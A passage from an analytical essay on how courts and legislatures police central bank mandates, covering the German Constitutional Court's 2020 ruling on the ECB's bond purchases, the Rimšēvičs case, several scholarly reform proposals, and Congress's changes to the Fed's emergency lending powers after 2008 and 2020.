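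They said little on the third step and dealt mainly with the ECB's precautions against losses on the bonds. They considered monetary policy so complex that a court could require only that the ECB use its expertise and the technical means it had. Hinarejos (2021) describes this approach as consistent with *Gauweiler*. The German judges had already explained their objections to that ruling.

### The German ruling of May 2020

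On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court refused to follow *Weiss*. The vote was seven to one, according to a law firm's briefing, Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs of the German Federal* (2020). Under the court's own test, it had to respect an EU ruling even when there were weighty arguments against it, and to allow the EU judges "a certain margin of error". A ruling would lose its force in Germany only if it was arbitrary or "not comprehensible". The court found that this was true of *Weiss*, at least where it held the programme proportionate.

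Both courts relied on proportionality to keep a broadly worded mandate in check, but the German Constitutional Court objected to how the EU judges had handled the third step of the test. They had never weighed the programme's help in raising inflation against its effects on public debt, savings, pensions, house prices and failing companies that cheap credit keeps alive. Without that comparison, the German court reasoned, the ECB needed only to name a monetary aim, and judges could not catch a programme whose real aim was to help governments borrow. Member states would then gradually lose control of economic policy.

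Since *Weiss* did not bind them on this point, the judges examined the ECB's decisions themselves. They accepted that the ECB's aim was legitimate and that the purchases could help to achieve it. They also found no manifest breach of the ban on monetary financing, partly because the ECB capped its purchases at 33% and spread them among countries by capital share. But the decisions contained no sign that the ECB had weighed the economic effects against the monetary aim, and no reasons that would let anyone check whether it had, so the judges declared them ultra vires.

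The judges said they could not decide whether the programme was disproportionate until the ECB had assessed this and explained the result. If the Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body, did not do so within three months, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part. The remedy was much milder than the words "ultra vires" suggest, since the ECB could satisfy the court without selling any bonds.

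European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records that the EU Court of Justice responded to the German Constitutional Court's judgment three days later, restating that it alone may declare that an EU institution has broken EU law. Letzler and Waibel report that the Commission later brought proceedings against Germany over the judgment and closed them in December 2021.

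The German judges acknowledged the EU court's main worry, that EU law would soon differ from country to country if every member state's courts could readily reject EU acts. But if national courts never checked those acts, EU institutions alone would decide what the treaties mean, even when a new reading amounted to an amendment that no parliament had approved. Neither court could yield completely without giving up something it regarded as essential to its role.

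The German judges had a weaker case for calling *Weiss* arbitrary. Their own survey of earlier cases showed that the EU judges generally do not carry out the third step of the test. They also conceded that light review of a broad discretion may well be normal in other areas of EU law. They replied that the EU judges do look at real effects in most fields, such as discrimination and trade barriers, and that the line between EU and national powers deserves at least as much care. That argument gives good reason to think *Weiss* wrong but little reason to think it incomprehensible. Any margin of error allowed to the EU judges should cover a ruling in which they applied their usual test.

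The balancing exercise is also awkward, because the treaty puts price stability first and the ECB has no mandate over pensions or house prices. Asking it to weigh them against inflation may draw it further into the economic policy that the German judges wanted to keep it out of. The judges replied that taking account of an effect is different from pursuing it. This works well enough for severe side effects but is less convincing for ordinary ones, because low interest rates nearly always hurt savers and help borrowers, and no legal rule sets how much of this is too much. Mendes, in *Constitutive powers and justification*, likewise finds proportionality and the duty to give reasons on "uncertain ground" when courts apply them to monetary policy with marked economic effects.

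### Can judges review what they don't understand?

Few judges can tell whether a €2 trillion programme was much too large. Perkins (2021) argues that courts should review central banks' decisions only to a limited extent, because of the unusual economic and political conditions in which the banks make them. Letzler and Waibel add that a central bank sometimes has to do things that look disproportionate. In 2012 Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Such a promise loses much of its effect if investors expect a court to limit it.

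One reply is that review can be light. Under the manifest-error test, a judge need only check that the ECB had evidence and that its conclusion was not plainly wrong, without producing a better forecast than the ECB's. The EU judges did this in *Weiss* with the inflation figures and the studies.

The other reply is the duty to give reasons. Bobić would have courts start by assuming that they may review everything. The decision-maker would then have to explain what kind of discretion it has and how it used that discretion, and both sides would bring evidence on how strict the review should be. Judges would examine whether the institution used its expertise properly, followed the required procedure, reached its conclusion coherently and went no further than its task required, but they would not retake the decision themselves. A judge can often spot a missing step in an argument without being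 able to supply it. The German judges said they had done roughly this. They declined to say how much weight house prices should carry, and objected only that the ECB had apparently given house prices no weight.

The two replies are in tension. Lighter review gives less protection to the powers that member states kept, which was the German complaint about *Weiss*. Stricter review of reasons protects those powers better, but a central bank with a large staff of economists can always write a longer explanation for a decision it has already made. Written reasons still have some value, because they commit the ECB to claims about costs and benefits that parliaments, critics and later judges can compare with what happened.

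### One country's court, twenty-one countries' currency

Many critics objected to the 2020 ruling because the German Constitutional Court had made it. One wrote in Just Money shortly afterwards that the ruling was dangerous because it "cloaks German hegemony in the mantle of democracy". The court was protecting the rights of the Bundestag, which only Germans can elect, but the ECB's policy also affects unemployed workers in Spain, whose interests differ from those of German savers. If every euro country's highest court did the same, the ECB could face twenty-one different interpretations of its mandate.

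Letzler and Waibel regard the German approach as an outlier and worry that it might lead the EU Court of Justice to apply a stricter test than its judges think the law requires, just to avoid another clash. That would harm the independence of both the court and the ECB.

In its defence, the German court claims authority only over German institutions, and only when an EU body has manifestly exceeded its powers and the breach is serious enough to shift the balance between the EU and its members. The first limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because Germany accounts for about a quarter of the ECB's capital. If the Bundesbank withdrew from a purchase programme, it would affect every country in the euro area.

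Someone who finds this objection decisive can still want courts to police the ECB, but would leave the job to the EU Court of Justice, which belongs to all the member states. The drawback is that nobody outside the EU's institutions could then object if that court let the ECB's mandate grow. German judges are unwilling to accept this because their constitution forbids Germany to let the EU decide the extent of its own powers.

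### When the court gets it wrong

The most serious objection to relying on judges is that a court could wrongly forbid bond purchases and, because the treaties are so hard to amend, leave the euro area without an important instrument in the middle of a crisis. The German judges did mention an override, under which the government and the Bundestag may initiate a treaty amendment that makes the ECB's action lawful after the fact, but Germany cannot complete that process alone.

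Under light review, a court intervenes only against obvious errors, so it will seldom block a sound programme but is more likely to approve one it should have stopped. A wrong approval is as hard to override as a wrong refusal, and member states may not notice for years that their powers have shrunk.

A central bank can comply more easily with a ruling about its reasons than with one about the substance of its decision. If a court holds only that the ECB failed to explain why it bought government bonds, the ECB can explain and continue the purchases. The 2020 ruling was of this kind, and the ECB could respond to it without any parliament voting on the treaty. This is probably the best answer that supporters of courts can give to the problem of override, though it applies only when judges ask for no more than an explanation.

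### *Rimšēvičs*: protecting a governor

Courts can also restrain governments on a central bank's behalf. In early 2018 the Latvian authorities barred the central bank's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties while they investigated him for corruption. *Latvia loses case to suspend indicted ECB official*, an Associated Press article in The Western Journal, reports that prosecutors charged him that June with taking bribes from a local bank in return for help with the financial regulator. The alleged bribes included €500,000 and a fishing holiday in eastern Russia. Rimšēvičs denied wrongdoing.

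The governor of each euro country's central bank also sits on the ECB's Governing Council. The suspension therefore left Latvia without a vote at the ECB's policy meetings, according to a Reuters report carried by Trend. A government that could suspend its governor at will could use the threat of suspension to influence monetary policy for the whole euro area.

The ECB's statute allows a governor, or the Governing Council, to challenge the governor's removal directly before the EU Court of Justice, and both Rimšēvičs and the ECB did so. Smits explains in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* that people who think a national measure breaks EU law normally have to sue in a national court, which may then ask the EU judges for an interpretation. Here the EU judges could strike down the Latvian decision themselves. According to Elderson, this is the only situation in which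 EU law gives them that power over a national measure.

The European Court of Justice first used its power to review a governor's removal from office on 26 February 2019. The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* (2019) reports that the court held that even a temporary ban on performing a governor's duties counts as relieving the governor from office. Without that rule, a government could suspend a governor for years without formally dismissing them.

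Rimšēvičs and the ECB had argued that only a criminal conviction could justify a suspension. The judges held instead that a state may suspend a governor during an investigation, but only if there are sufficient indications of serious misconduct. Latvia had not produced what they called the "slightest evidence", so they annulled the suspension without deciding whether Rimšēvičs was guilty.

Like *Cook*, the Rimšēvičs case concerned who may hold office and did not change the bank's powers. The court had been very reluctant to question the ECB's forecasts in *Weiss*, but eleven weeks later it readily asked a government for its evidence. Rimšēvičs could not have relied on a national parliament to protect him, because most European governments depend on a parliamentary majority and can usually count on its votes.

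## The case for dividing the work between them

Congress can rewrite the Fed's mandate but rarely does. The EU's judges can rule on what the ECB has done, but they cannot give it powers that the treaties leave out. Several scholars therefore want legislatures and courts to divide the work of guarding the mandate, and others want the central bank to state its own limits in public. They disagree about who should act first, what a legislature's silence means and who may object.

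### Rulings that send a question back to Congress

American judges decide how much to defer to the Fed based on which of its jobs it is doing. They leave interest rates alone but treat the Fed much like any other agency when it regulates banks. In *Judging the Fed* (2021), Ostrowski argues that the jobs now overlap too much for this to work. When the Fed bought mortgage bonds after 2008, it was both lowering long-term interest rates and rescuing a particular market. In the pandemic it lent to large employers, cities and states, and one of its programmes limited borrowers' share buybacks, which looks more like regulation. Ostrowski would have judges look at a programme's purpose and apply four principles.

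Judges distort policy if they approve almost anything that the Fed calls monetary policy. Its officials then have a reason to prefer such measures, or to give other measures that label, even when regulation would work better. Misleading labels are especially harmful for a central bank because its announcements move markets only if investors believe them. Courts should therefore ignore the label and make officials explain how the measure serves the mandate.

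The second principle is to prompt Congress to clarify the Fed's powers. The Fed has little reason to ask for clearer powers as long as hardly anyone can challenge its existing ones in court. Ostrowski gives the example of *United States v. Wells Fargo* (2019), in which an appeals court held that the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, covers loans from the regional Reserve Banks. The Fed's Board had argued that the Act did not cover them. If the Board thinks such lawsuits would disrupt lending in the next crisis, it can ask Congress for an exemption.

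Timing is the third. An order that stops a rescue programme during a panic could do great damage, but the same ruling a few years later would settle the law before the next panic. Judges should refuse emergency orders against the Fed in a crisis and examine the legal questions once markets are calm. They could then forbid new loans under an unlawful programme and leave existing contracts alone. Lawsuits are often slow enough for this to happen anyway. A former shareholder of AIG, the insurer that the Fed rescued in September 2008, brought two suits in November 2011, and an appeals court did not decide the second until May 2017.

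Finally, courts should let the Fed experiment within its expertise, as long as it can say where that expertise ends. Ostrowski compares two cases about bank mergers, which the Fed could block in "the public interest". In 1962 a court upheld the Fed's refusal of a merger that the Fed thought would concentrate Minnesota's banking too much. In 1973 another court overturned a refusal that the Fed had based on the lower price offered to minority shareholders. The judges set a limit on what "the public interest" covered because the Fed had proposed none.

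Under this scheme the Fed acts first, a court reviews the action later and Congress can override the ruling. If Congress does nothing, the ruling stands. After a ruling against the Fed, its supporters must pass a bill to restore the doubtful power, whereas without the ruling its opponents would have had to pass one to remove it. Either side can usually block the other's bill in the Senate, so the ruling may well stand even if it was meant to start a discussion with Congress.

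The scheme also needs plaintiffs, and courts would still turn most of them away under the doctrines applied to Raichle and the senators. *Loper Bright* has since weakened the fourth principle, because courts no longer owe deference to the Fed's reading of a statute on the basis of its expertise alone.

### Three levels of authority

Heynen argues that the Fed should consult Congress before it acts, and borrows a scale from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. On Jackson's scale, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has been silent, and "at its lowest ebb" when the action goes against Congress's will.

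On this scale, the Fed can act decisively when Congress approves. In 2020 Congress backed the Fed's pandemic lending in the CARES Act, an emergency spending law, although it was doubtful whether the Federal Reserve Act allowed some of that lending. Heynen thinks that if Congress had stayed silent, the Fed would have had much less room to lend outside the financial system and should have moved cautiously. If Congress had forbidden such lending, the Fed would have had almost no power to do it. The scale does not apply to ordinary interest-rate decisions, because they are the core of the Fed's work and it should always be able to make them alone.

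Heynen acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. A president who defies Congress may still have powers of his own under the Constitution, but the Fed has only the powers Congress gave it. Any Fed action at the lowest level is therefore illegal, and the difficult cases are all at the middle level. Treating Congress's silence as a reason for caution is better than treating it as consent, but officials still cannot know how much caution is enough.

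Heynen suggests that the Fed wait for explicit approval before it takes on a new task or a contested subject such as wealth inequality. Informal coordination might be enough for smaller matters and emergencies. The Fed has already taken a similar position on a digital dollar, which it said it would not issue without "clear support from Congress".

Approval has its own risks. Heynen warns that the backing of Congress and the Treasury in 2020 may have made the Fed less restrained, and that it drew the Fed into programmes that helped some groups more than others. Informal coordination is even riskier, because a few friendly committee members cannot change a statute. The scale is mainly a guide for the Fed's own officials. It gives nobody a new right to sue, although a judge who did hear a case could use it to decide how much to defer to the Fed.

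### No delegation without a clear objective

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, would have the legislature settle more of the argument when it writes the mandate. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, argues that a legislature may insulate monetary policy from elections only if it sets an objective that it can monitor. A numerical inflation target meets this test, but "price stability and full employment over the medium to long term" does not, because almost any result can be presented as a success.

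Monitoring matters to Tucker's argument because he does not assume that independence alone will keep central bankers to their mandate. They keep to it partly to earn the respect of the public and their peers, who must be able to see whether they have succeeded. Legislators must also understand what they have delegated. Tucker expects they could explain an inflation target to a voter, but not the "equilibrium real interest rate" on which most formulas for setting interest rates depend. The law should therefore fix the target and leave the formula to the bank. It should also settle any major questions of who gains and who loses, and the bank should stay out of matters that are neither in its mandate nor closely connected with it.

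Courts would enforce the first of these conditions against the legislature. Since the 1920s the US Supreme Court has required Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" when delegating power to them, but it has not seriously applied this test since 1935. Tucker would revive it for agencies insulated from both the president and Congress.

The Fed's present objectives look very much like the example that fails. If a court struck them down and Congress could not agree on new ones, the Fed would have no valid objectives, so Congress's failure to act would do more harm here than under the other proposals. Tucker doubts that Congress would write a clear mandate. Its members save time and avoid blame by keeping mandates vague, and judges who know how hard it is to pass a law have good reason not to interfere. It is then up to the Fed's leaders to restrain themselves. For example, they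 could have consulted the public about the 2% inflation target instead of discussing it privately with members of Congress.

A central bank with a target of exactly 2% inflation still has much to decide, including whose bonds to buy. Van 't Klooster describes four steps between a mandate and a central bank's daily business. The bank turns the general goals into measurable objectives, chooses a strategy and instruments, sets interest rates, and trades in the markets. Legislatures seldom take part in any of these steps, though governments sometimes help with the first. In Britain, for example, the Treasury gives the Bank of England its inflation target.

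### Filling the gaps in the ECB's mandate

*The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss* (de Boer and van 't Klooster, 2020) uses the term "authorization gaps" for choices with far-reaching consequences on which the mandate gives almost no guidance. When European governments designed the ECB in the early 1990s, they expected it to control inflation by setting short-term interest rates. The treaty therefore did not settle whether the ECB should buy bonds on an enormous scale, as it did from 2015, or accept the risk of deflation.

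De Boer and van 't Klooster think that neither court could fix this. In the bond-buying cases, the EU judges mostly accepted the ECB's choices, which left unelected central bankers in charge. The German judges took part in the choice themselves, though they were also unelected. One of the German court's judges, Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, had written in an earlier dissent that such a role for her court would be "an anomaly of questionable democratic character".

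They propose that the member states and the EU's political institutions guide the ECB on its new choices, which they believe is possible without amending the treaties. But Article 130 forbids governments and EU institutions from trying to influence the ECB's decision-makers, and forbids the ECB from seeking instructions. A vote ordering it to buy particular bonds would surely break that rule. The ECB's secondary objective probably leaves more room for guidance, because elected politicians make the economic policies that the bank must support. If they stated which policies mattered most, the ECB would have a democratic basis for choosing among them and could still refuse anything that endangered price stability.

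The economist Bill Mitchell doubts that this would be enough. He argues in *ECB operations are like the wild west and beyond democratic legitimacy* that the gap will remain until the EU fundamentally changes its treaties and acquires a genuine European government with its own budget. Mendes (2023) is more hopeful about what the European Parliament can do now. Judges used proportionality and the duty to give reasons to test the ECB's bond purchases, and Mendes suggests that members of the Parliament could use the same principles in their regular hearings with the bank. Members can ask why a smaller programme would not have worked, and they do not have to prove that the larger one was illegal.

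Ideally, elected bodies would give the ECB guidance before it was needed. In practice, crises have come before the guidance, and the ECB still has to choose if politicians say nothing.

### Publishing the bank's own reading of the law

Outsiders can hardly police a mandate if they don't know how the central bank interprets it. In *Towards an Administrative Law of Central Banking* (2021), Conti-Brown, Listokin and Parrillo want the Fed to publish its legal interpretations, and their main evidence comes from the 2008 crisis.

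The Fed could lend to almost any firm in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the loan was "indorsed or otherwise secured to the satisfaction of" a Reserve Bank. In March 2008 it used this power to save the investment bank Bear Stearns, without publicly explaining how the rescue met those conditions. In September it let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and a day later it lent AIG $85 billion. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, soon said the law had left the Fed no choice, because Lehman did not have enough collateral.

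Six months after Lehman's collapse, however, Fed lawyers concluded in a confidential memo that the law imposed "no requirements on the amount or type of security". They pointed out that Congress had required emergency loans to be indorsed and secured, but had changed "and" to "or" in 1935. The memo became public only because a commission investigating the crisis for Congress asked for it. Fed lawyers have since argued that the two positions are consistent, because Lehman needed an unlimited guarantee rather than a secured loan. Six of the commission's members thought that the Fed was using the law to excuse a bad decision, while three thought that it could not lawfully have saved the firm.

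Conti-Brown and colleagues object that outsiders could not plan around the two readings, without claiming that either was unreasonable. After the rescue of Bear Stearns, many people assumed that the Fed would save any large firm, and over the summer Lehman turned away buyers in the hope of better terms.

Conti-Brown and colleagues propose guidance documents, which the Fed can revise much more easily than formal regulations. In calm periods, the Fed would describe the outer limits of its powers. As trouble built up, it would state whether conditions yet counted as an emergency. It would explain its decisions during the crisis, then return to general guidance afterwards to avoid restricting its choices in the next one. Since 2010 the Fed has had to justify each use of its emergency power to Congress within seven days, but it need not explain a refusal like the one Lehman received. Conti-Brown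 and colleagues would like it to explain the most important refusals voluntarily, because a legal duty could bring too many lawsuits. Under their proposal, the Fed would lose some flexibility and might commit itself early to a policy that turns out to be bad.

The Fed has recorded its interpretations of the law for decades, for its own use, in the Doomsday Book. *What Is in the Federal Reserve's Doomsday Book?* (Kuvvet, 2024) reports that the New York Fed's lawyers have kept the book in some form since the early 1990s. It contains model loan agreements, draft announcements and a set of "Powers Opinions" on what the Reserve Banks may lawfully do in an emergency. Timothy Geithner, who led the New York Fed in 2008, kept a copy in his office. He later wrote that the book was the source of the idea for the loan that kept Bear Stearns from failing for a few vital days.

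The book attracted public attention in 2014, when AIG investors were suing the government over the terms of the bailout. Their lawyer, David Boies, read a description of it aloud in court (Legal History Blog, 2014). The investors argued that it showed the Fed had broken its own rules by taking a 79.9% stake in AIG. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Fed Is Silent on Doomsday Book a Blueprint for Fighting Crises*, government lawyers interrupted their defence of the $40 billion case to ask the judge to keep the book sealed. The New York Fed's lawyer told the court that the book was the only one of tens of thousands of documents that the bank wanted to keep confidential.

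Kuvvet asked for the book in May 2022. The reply reproduced in the New York Fed's *Doomsday Book* (2023) is dated 21 June 2022, and the bank released the 2006 and 2012 versions. Neither includes the legal memos themselves. Notes on the Crises' *The New York Federal Reserve's "Doomsday Book" Has Been (Partially) Revealed* compares the released text to an "annotated bibliography".

The text still revealed the split between the New York Fed and the Board. Nova Southeastern University's *Professor Delves Into Federal Reserve's Emergency Actions* traces that split mainly to the section on emergency lending and one on buying government securities. The book also does not settle how abnormal conditions must be to count as an emergency. The Board's more cautious reading checked the Fed's powers from within, but it tended to give way in a crisis. If the Fed published only its final position, Congress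 would never learn that the Fed's own lawyers had doubted it, and those doubts may be the most useful thing for a legislator to know.

Kuvvet hopes that disclosure will help the public press the Fed to interpret the law more strictly, or press Congress to pass stricter laws. But the account from Nova Southeastern University, where Kuvvet teaches, suggests that clearer limits from Congress may be futile if the New York Fed's lawyers can find a precedent for virtually any emergency measure. This is probably too pessimistic, since Congress restricted emergency loans to individual financial firms after the rescues of 2008, and in 2020 the Fed relied on broad programmes that Congress had endorsed.

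Publishing legal opinions requires no vote in Congress, so it can happen even when Congress is deadlocked. It does not give anyone a way to enforce the limits, because reading an opinion is not an injury that would let an outsider sue.

### A request to favour low-carbon bonds

Suppose a central bank buys corporate bonds to lower long-term interest rates, and campaigners ask it to buy more from companies with low carbon emissions. If it agreed, those companies would borrow more cheaply than their competitors. Heynen reads the Federal Reserve Act as ruling out purchases of private green bonds, which would settle the question for the Fed. The proposals differ more if the law allows the bank to buy corporate bonds and does not mention carbon.

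| Proposal | Who acts first | If the legislature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrowski | The central bank | It can try, but a court should later examine the choice closely |
| Heynen | The central bank, by asking the legislature | It should hold back from so contested a task |
| Tucker | The legislature | It should not favour low-carbon companies |
| De Boer and van 't Klooster | Elected bodies, by giving guidance | It must still choose, without democratic authorization |
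| Conti-Brown and colleagues | The central bank, by publishing its reading of the law | Its published reading stands |

Ostrowski is less permissive here than the table may suggest. In Ostrowski's view, testing whether banks could survive climate shocks is well within the Fed's expertise, but making loans depend on a company's carbon footprint is near or beyond the limits of that expertise, and democratic debate should settle whether to support markets for green technology. Heynen and Tucker would presumably agree, so the three differ mainly about what the central bank may do until that question is settled.

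De Boer and van 't Klooster question whether waiting is neutral. Oil companies and carmakers issue a lot of bonds, so a central bank that buys in proportion to the market will buy many of theirs and make their borrowing cheaper. Ignoring carbon therefore has environmental effects too. Someone who shares Tucker's view could reply that following the market at least keeps officials from choosing the winners. If officials are allowed to favour companies for low emissions, they may later favour companies for providing jobs in a minister's home region. This is a good reason to want someone other than those officials to write the rule, but it doesn't make buying in proportion to the market neutral.

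The bank could also justify the same purchases by arguing that companies with high emissions are riskier borrowers, because future carbon taxes may leave them unable to repay. Heynen accepts that central banks may respond to climate risks that threaten prices or the financial system. Under Ostrowski's first principle, a court would test the bank's argument by comparing the size of its preference for low-emission companies with the evidence of extra risk. The court might accept a modest preference, but a refusal to hold any oil company's bonds, however safe, would need some other authority. Published guidance would help because it would commit the bank to one reason before it started buying.

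The right to object in court would be unequal. A coal company whose bonds the Fed avoided would have a much more definite injury than an investor complaining about tight money, and it could compare itself to the state banks that Justice Holmes protected. A climate group that thought the Fed was buying too many oil companies' bonds would almost certainly lack standing. German voters can go to court more easily, but they usually complain that the ECB has done too much. Judicial policing would therefore tend to push a central bank towards ignoring carbon, whatever the mandate required. Both sides can lobby a legislature, so even people who would otherwise trust the courts to police the mandate have a good reason to leave this choice to elected politicians.

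## What each check has done and how long it took

Defenders of Congress expect it to correct the Fed when the Fed goes too far, and defenders of the courts expect judges to step in when politicians do not. There is some evidence on both from the years since 2008. Congress rewrote the Fed's emergency lending power after the financial crisis, backed much wider lending in the pandemic and closed those programmes nine months later. It never acted on the Fed's purchases of mortgage bonds. In Germany, judges ruled against an ECB bond programme more than five years after the ECB adopted it, and the ECB responded without selling any bonds.

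### A lending power from the Depression

Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932. It lets the Fed lend outside the banking system in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service counts 123 such loans to ordinary businesses by 1936, totaling $1.5 million. The Fed then made no loans to non-banks under the section until 2008.

Congress loosened the section in the meantime. Borrowers originally had to offer the kinds of collateral that banks could pledge for ordinary Fed loans, and securities firms might not own any. In 1991 Senator Christopher Dodd sponsored an amendment that dropped this condition so that the Fed could lend to such firms if a stock market crash like the one in 1987 happened again.

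The Fed judged for itself whether most of the conditions that remained in 2008 were met. At least five of its seven governors had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", or all the available governors if there were fewer than five. Because of vacancies, only four voted on at least one loan that year. The loan had to be secured to the Reserve Bank's satisfaction, and the Fed needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from banks. The interest rate had to follow the standard for ordinary loans to banks. The section set no maximum amount, and nobody outside the Fed had to agree.

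### From the AIG loan to the Dodd-Frank Act

The Federal Reserve Board (2008) announced the AIG loan of up to $85 billion at nine in the evening on 16 September 2008. The loan had a 24-month term and an interest rate 8.5 percentage points above a standard interbank rate, with all of AIG's assets as collateral. The government also received a stake in the company and the right to veto dividends. The Board justified the loan by saying that a disorderly failure could raise borrowing costs and weaken the whole economy.

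In November the Fed restructured the rescue and pledged to buy up to $52.5 billion of AIG's troubled assets. Section 13(3) allowed it to make loans, so it set up its own companies and lent them the money to buy the assets. It had used the same method for Bear Stearns. The Congressional Research Service quotes the legal scholar Alexander Mehra, who wrote that such deals were loans "in form" but "in substance" moved the firms' assets onto the Fed's balance sheet.

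Emergency credit peaked at $710 billion that month. The Dodd-Frank Act changed section 13(3) on 21 July 2010, 673 days after the AIG loan. The crisis lending was over or running down by then, so the new limits were for the next crisis. The borrowers eventually repaid all of the lending with interest, and the Fed made more than $30 billion.

Before the act, the Fed could lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation". Congress replaced those words with "participant in any program or facility with broad-based eligibility", to stop the Fed designing a loan for one company. The Treasury secretary now had to approve each programme in advance. Congress also banned loans to insolvent firms and programmes built to take assets off a single company's balance sheet. The Fed had to publish records of its emergency loans after a delay, and Congress's auditors had to examine the programmes. Congress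 kept the words "unusual and exigent" in the law without defining them.

The same act created a procedure for winding down large financial firms that fail. Fed officials had asked for one, having defended the rescues by arguing that ordinary bankruptcy would spread the panic. Ben Bernanke later wrote that the power to lend to individual troubled firms was "no longer needed" once the procedure existed. Judges who found the AIG loan unlawful could have forbidden another one, but they could not have given officials a different way to handle the next large failure. The courts were also slower than Congress. The appeals court decided the AIG shareholder's case in May 2017, more than eight years after the loan, and the shareholder won nothing.

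Congress left the details to the Fed, which had to write a rule "as soon as is practicable". The Fed proposed one in December 2013 and adopted the final version on 18 December 2015, 1,976 days after the act. Some commenters complained that the draft did not really define terms such as "broadly based". The final rule requires that at least five borrowers be eligible for any programme. It also bars the Fed from lending to a healthy firm so that the firm can save a failing one, as the Fed did when JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns. The statute did not require that second limit.

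It is hard to establish why the Fed went further than it had to. Four weeks earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cut back the lending power again. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, said the bill would "essentially repeal" what was left of that power. The bill never became law, but it may have influenced the Fed, because a central bank facing such a bill has a reason to give Congress part of what it wants.

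### Lending with Congress's money

The Fed again acted before Congress in March 2020. *Unlucky*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case of the later limits on this lending, gives the dates. On 17 March the Fed revived two of its 2008 programmes. On 23 March it announced that it would buy corporate bonds and intended to lend to smaller businesses. The CARES Act became law on 27 March, ten days after the first announcement. In April the Fed added a programme for states and cities and published the full terms of its business loans.

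The act provided up to $500 billion, mostly to absorb losses on the Fed's programmes. The Treasury had reportedly asked for money to lend to businesses itself. According to *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* (Labonte, 2021), Congress instead directed most of the money to programmes that the Fed would design and run, though the Treasury could in principle have run them all. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair at the time, said that the Fed had "lending powers, not spending powers". Labonte doubts that lending and spending stay separate in a long slump, when many borrowers may never be able to repay and somebody has to choose whom to help. By giving the programmes to the Fed, Congress pushed it towards such political choices.

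For most of these programmes the Fed again set up a company. The Treasury invested in it and took the first losses, the Fed lent it the rest of the money, and the company bought bonds or loans. The Dodd-Frank Act had neither authorized nor forbidden this structure.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Fed needed Congress's permission. The legal scholar Menand argues in *The Logic and Limits of the Federal Reserve Act* that lending to ordinary businesses, non-profits and municipalities "does not otherwise square with the law". White & Case point out that the Fed announced several programmes before the CARES Act passed, and conclude that it already had the authority. The dates don't establish that, because an announcement shows only what the Fed's lawyers believed. The Treasury had also sent Congress its proposal on 18 March, so by 23 March the Fed had good reason to expect support.

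Few borrowers used the Fed programmes that had CARES Act money. The programmes had a combined limit of $1.95 trillion, and Labonte puts the amount outstanding at the end of 2020 at $40.7 billion, about 2% of the limit. The programme for buying newly issued corporate bonds bought none, and only the state of Illinois and New York's transit authority used the municipal one. Labonte suggests that markets recovered before most borrowers needed the Fed, and that the Fed's terms were worse than those of private lenders. Both explanations can be true, and a promise to lend can calm a market without a loan. Menand is more critical, because the Fed charged businesses and cities penalty rates while financial firms borrowed at market rates or below. Menand attributes this to the Fed's design, since it has close ties to banks and little experience of lending to anyone else.

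### How the programmes closed

The CARES Act barred the Treasury from making new investments in the Fed's programmes after 31 December 2020. As the date approached, members of Congress disagreed about whether the lending should continue. Some argued that markets had recovered and that the Fed might crowd out private lenders. Others thought it reckless to withdraw support while the pandemic was worsening.

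On 19 November, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin sent a letter that closed the programmes at the end of the year and asked for the unused money back. He took the deadline to mean that Congress wanted the lending itself to stop, although the text limited only the Treasury's investments. The Fed disagreed but agreed the next day to return the money. It could not have continued the programmes alone, because since 2010 it has needed the Treasury secretary's approval to extend an emergency programme.

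Congress acted on 27 December, 275 days after the CARES Act. It cancelled $429 billion of the funding and barred the Fed from reopening the programmes for corporate bonds, municipal debt and business loans. Joe Biden was due to take office in less than four weeks, and Labonte explains that without the statute, the next Treasury secretary could have reversed the decision in Mnuchin's letter.

Senator Patrick Toomey of Pennsylvania, who had the provision put into the bill, wanted the programmes to end permanently. The final text was a compromise with members who feared limiting the Fed's options in the next crisis, and White & Case find that it restricts very little. It bars the Treasury from using its main stabilization fund for a programme that is "the same as" one of the closed ones. White & Case conclude that the Fed could still open a very similar programme, or the same one with money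 from elsewhere. Another section preserves the Fed's emergency powers as they stood before the CARES Act. Congress therefore closed particular programmes quickly but left the Fed's general power almost unchanged.

This is still the clearest case of a guardian ending something a central bank was doing. It required a deadline written in advance and a Treasury secretary who wanted to enforce it, and the final vote was on a large spending and relief package.

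### The purchases Congress left alone

In November 2008 the Fed announced that it would buy mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay investors out of homeowners' mortgage payments. It bought $1.25 trillion of them in the first round and started buying again in 2012. In 2020 it added $800 billion while calming the pandemic panic, then bought another $40 billion a month until it began to slow its purchases in November 2021.

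Menand accepts that the Fed has the legal authority to make the mortgage purchases, but objects that they depart from what Congress built the Fed to do. Most money is bank deposits, and Congress designed the Fed to influence how much of it banks create. Traditional bond purchases adjust banks' reserves. The mortgage purchases aimed more directly to make home loans cheaper and existing mortgage bonds more valuable. Bernanke reported in October 2009 that rates on 30-year mortgages had fallen by about one and a half percentage points since the announcement. The lower rates helped people who owned or were buying homes and raised house prices for everyone else, which makes the purchases look more like government spending than monetary policy.

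Menand supports this with Senator Carter Glass's 1935 testimony to a Senate hearing that Congress had never intended the Reserve Banks to "go into speculative transactions". Glass was one of the Fed's founders, but one senator's account of a purpose is weak evidence against wording that Congress has kept in force. Menand's stronger argument is that Congress freed the Fed from most political and judicial oversight because its job was narrow, so the case for that freedom weakens as the job grows.

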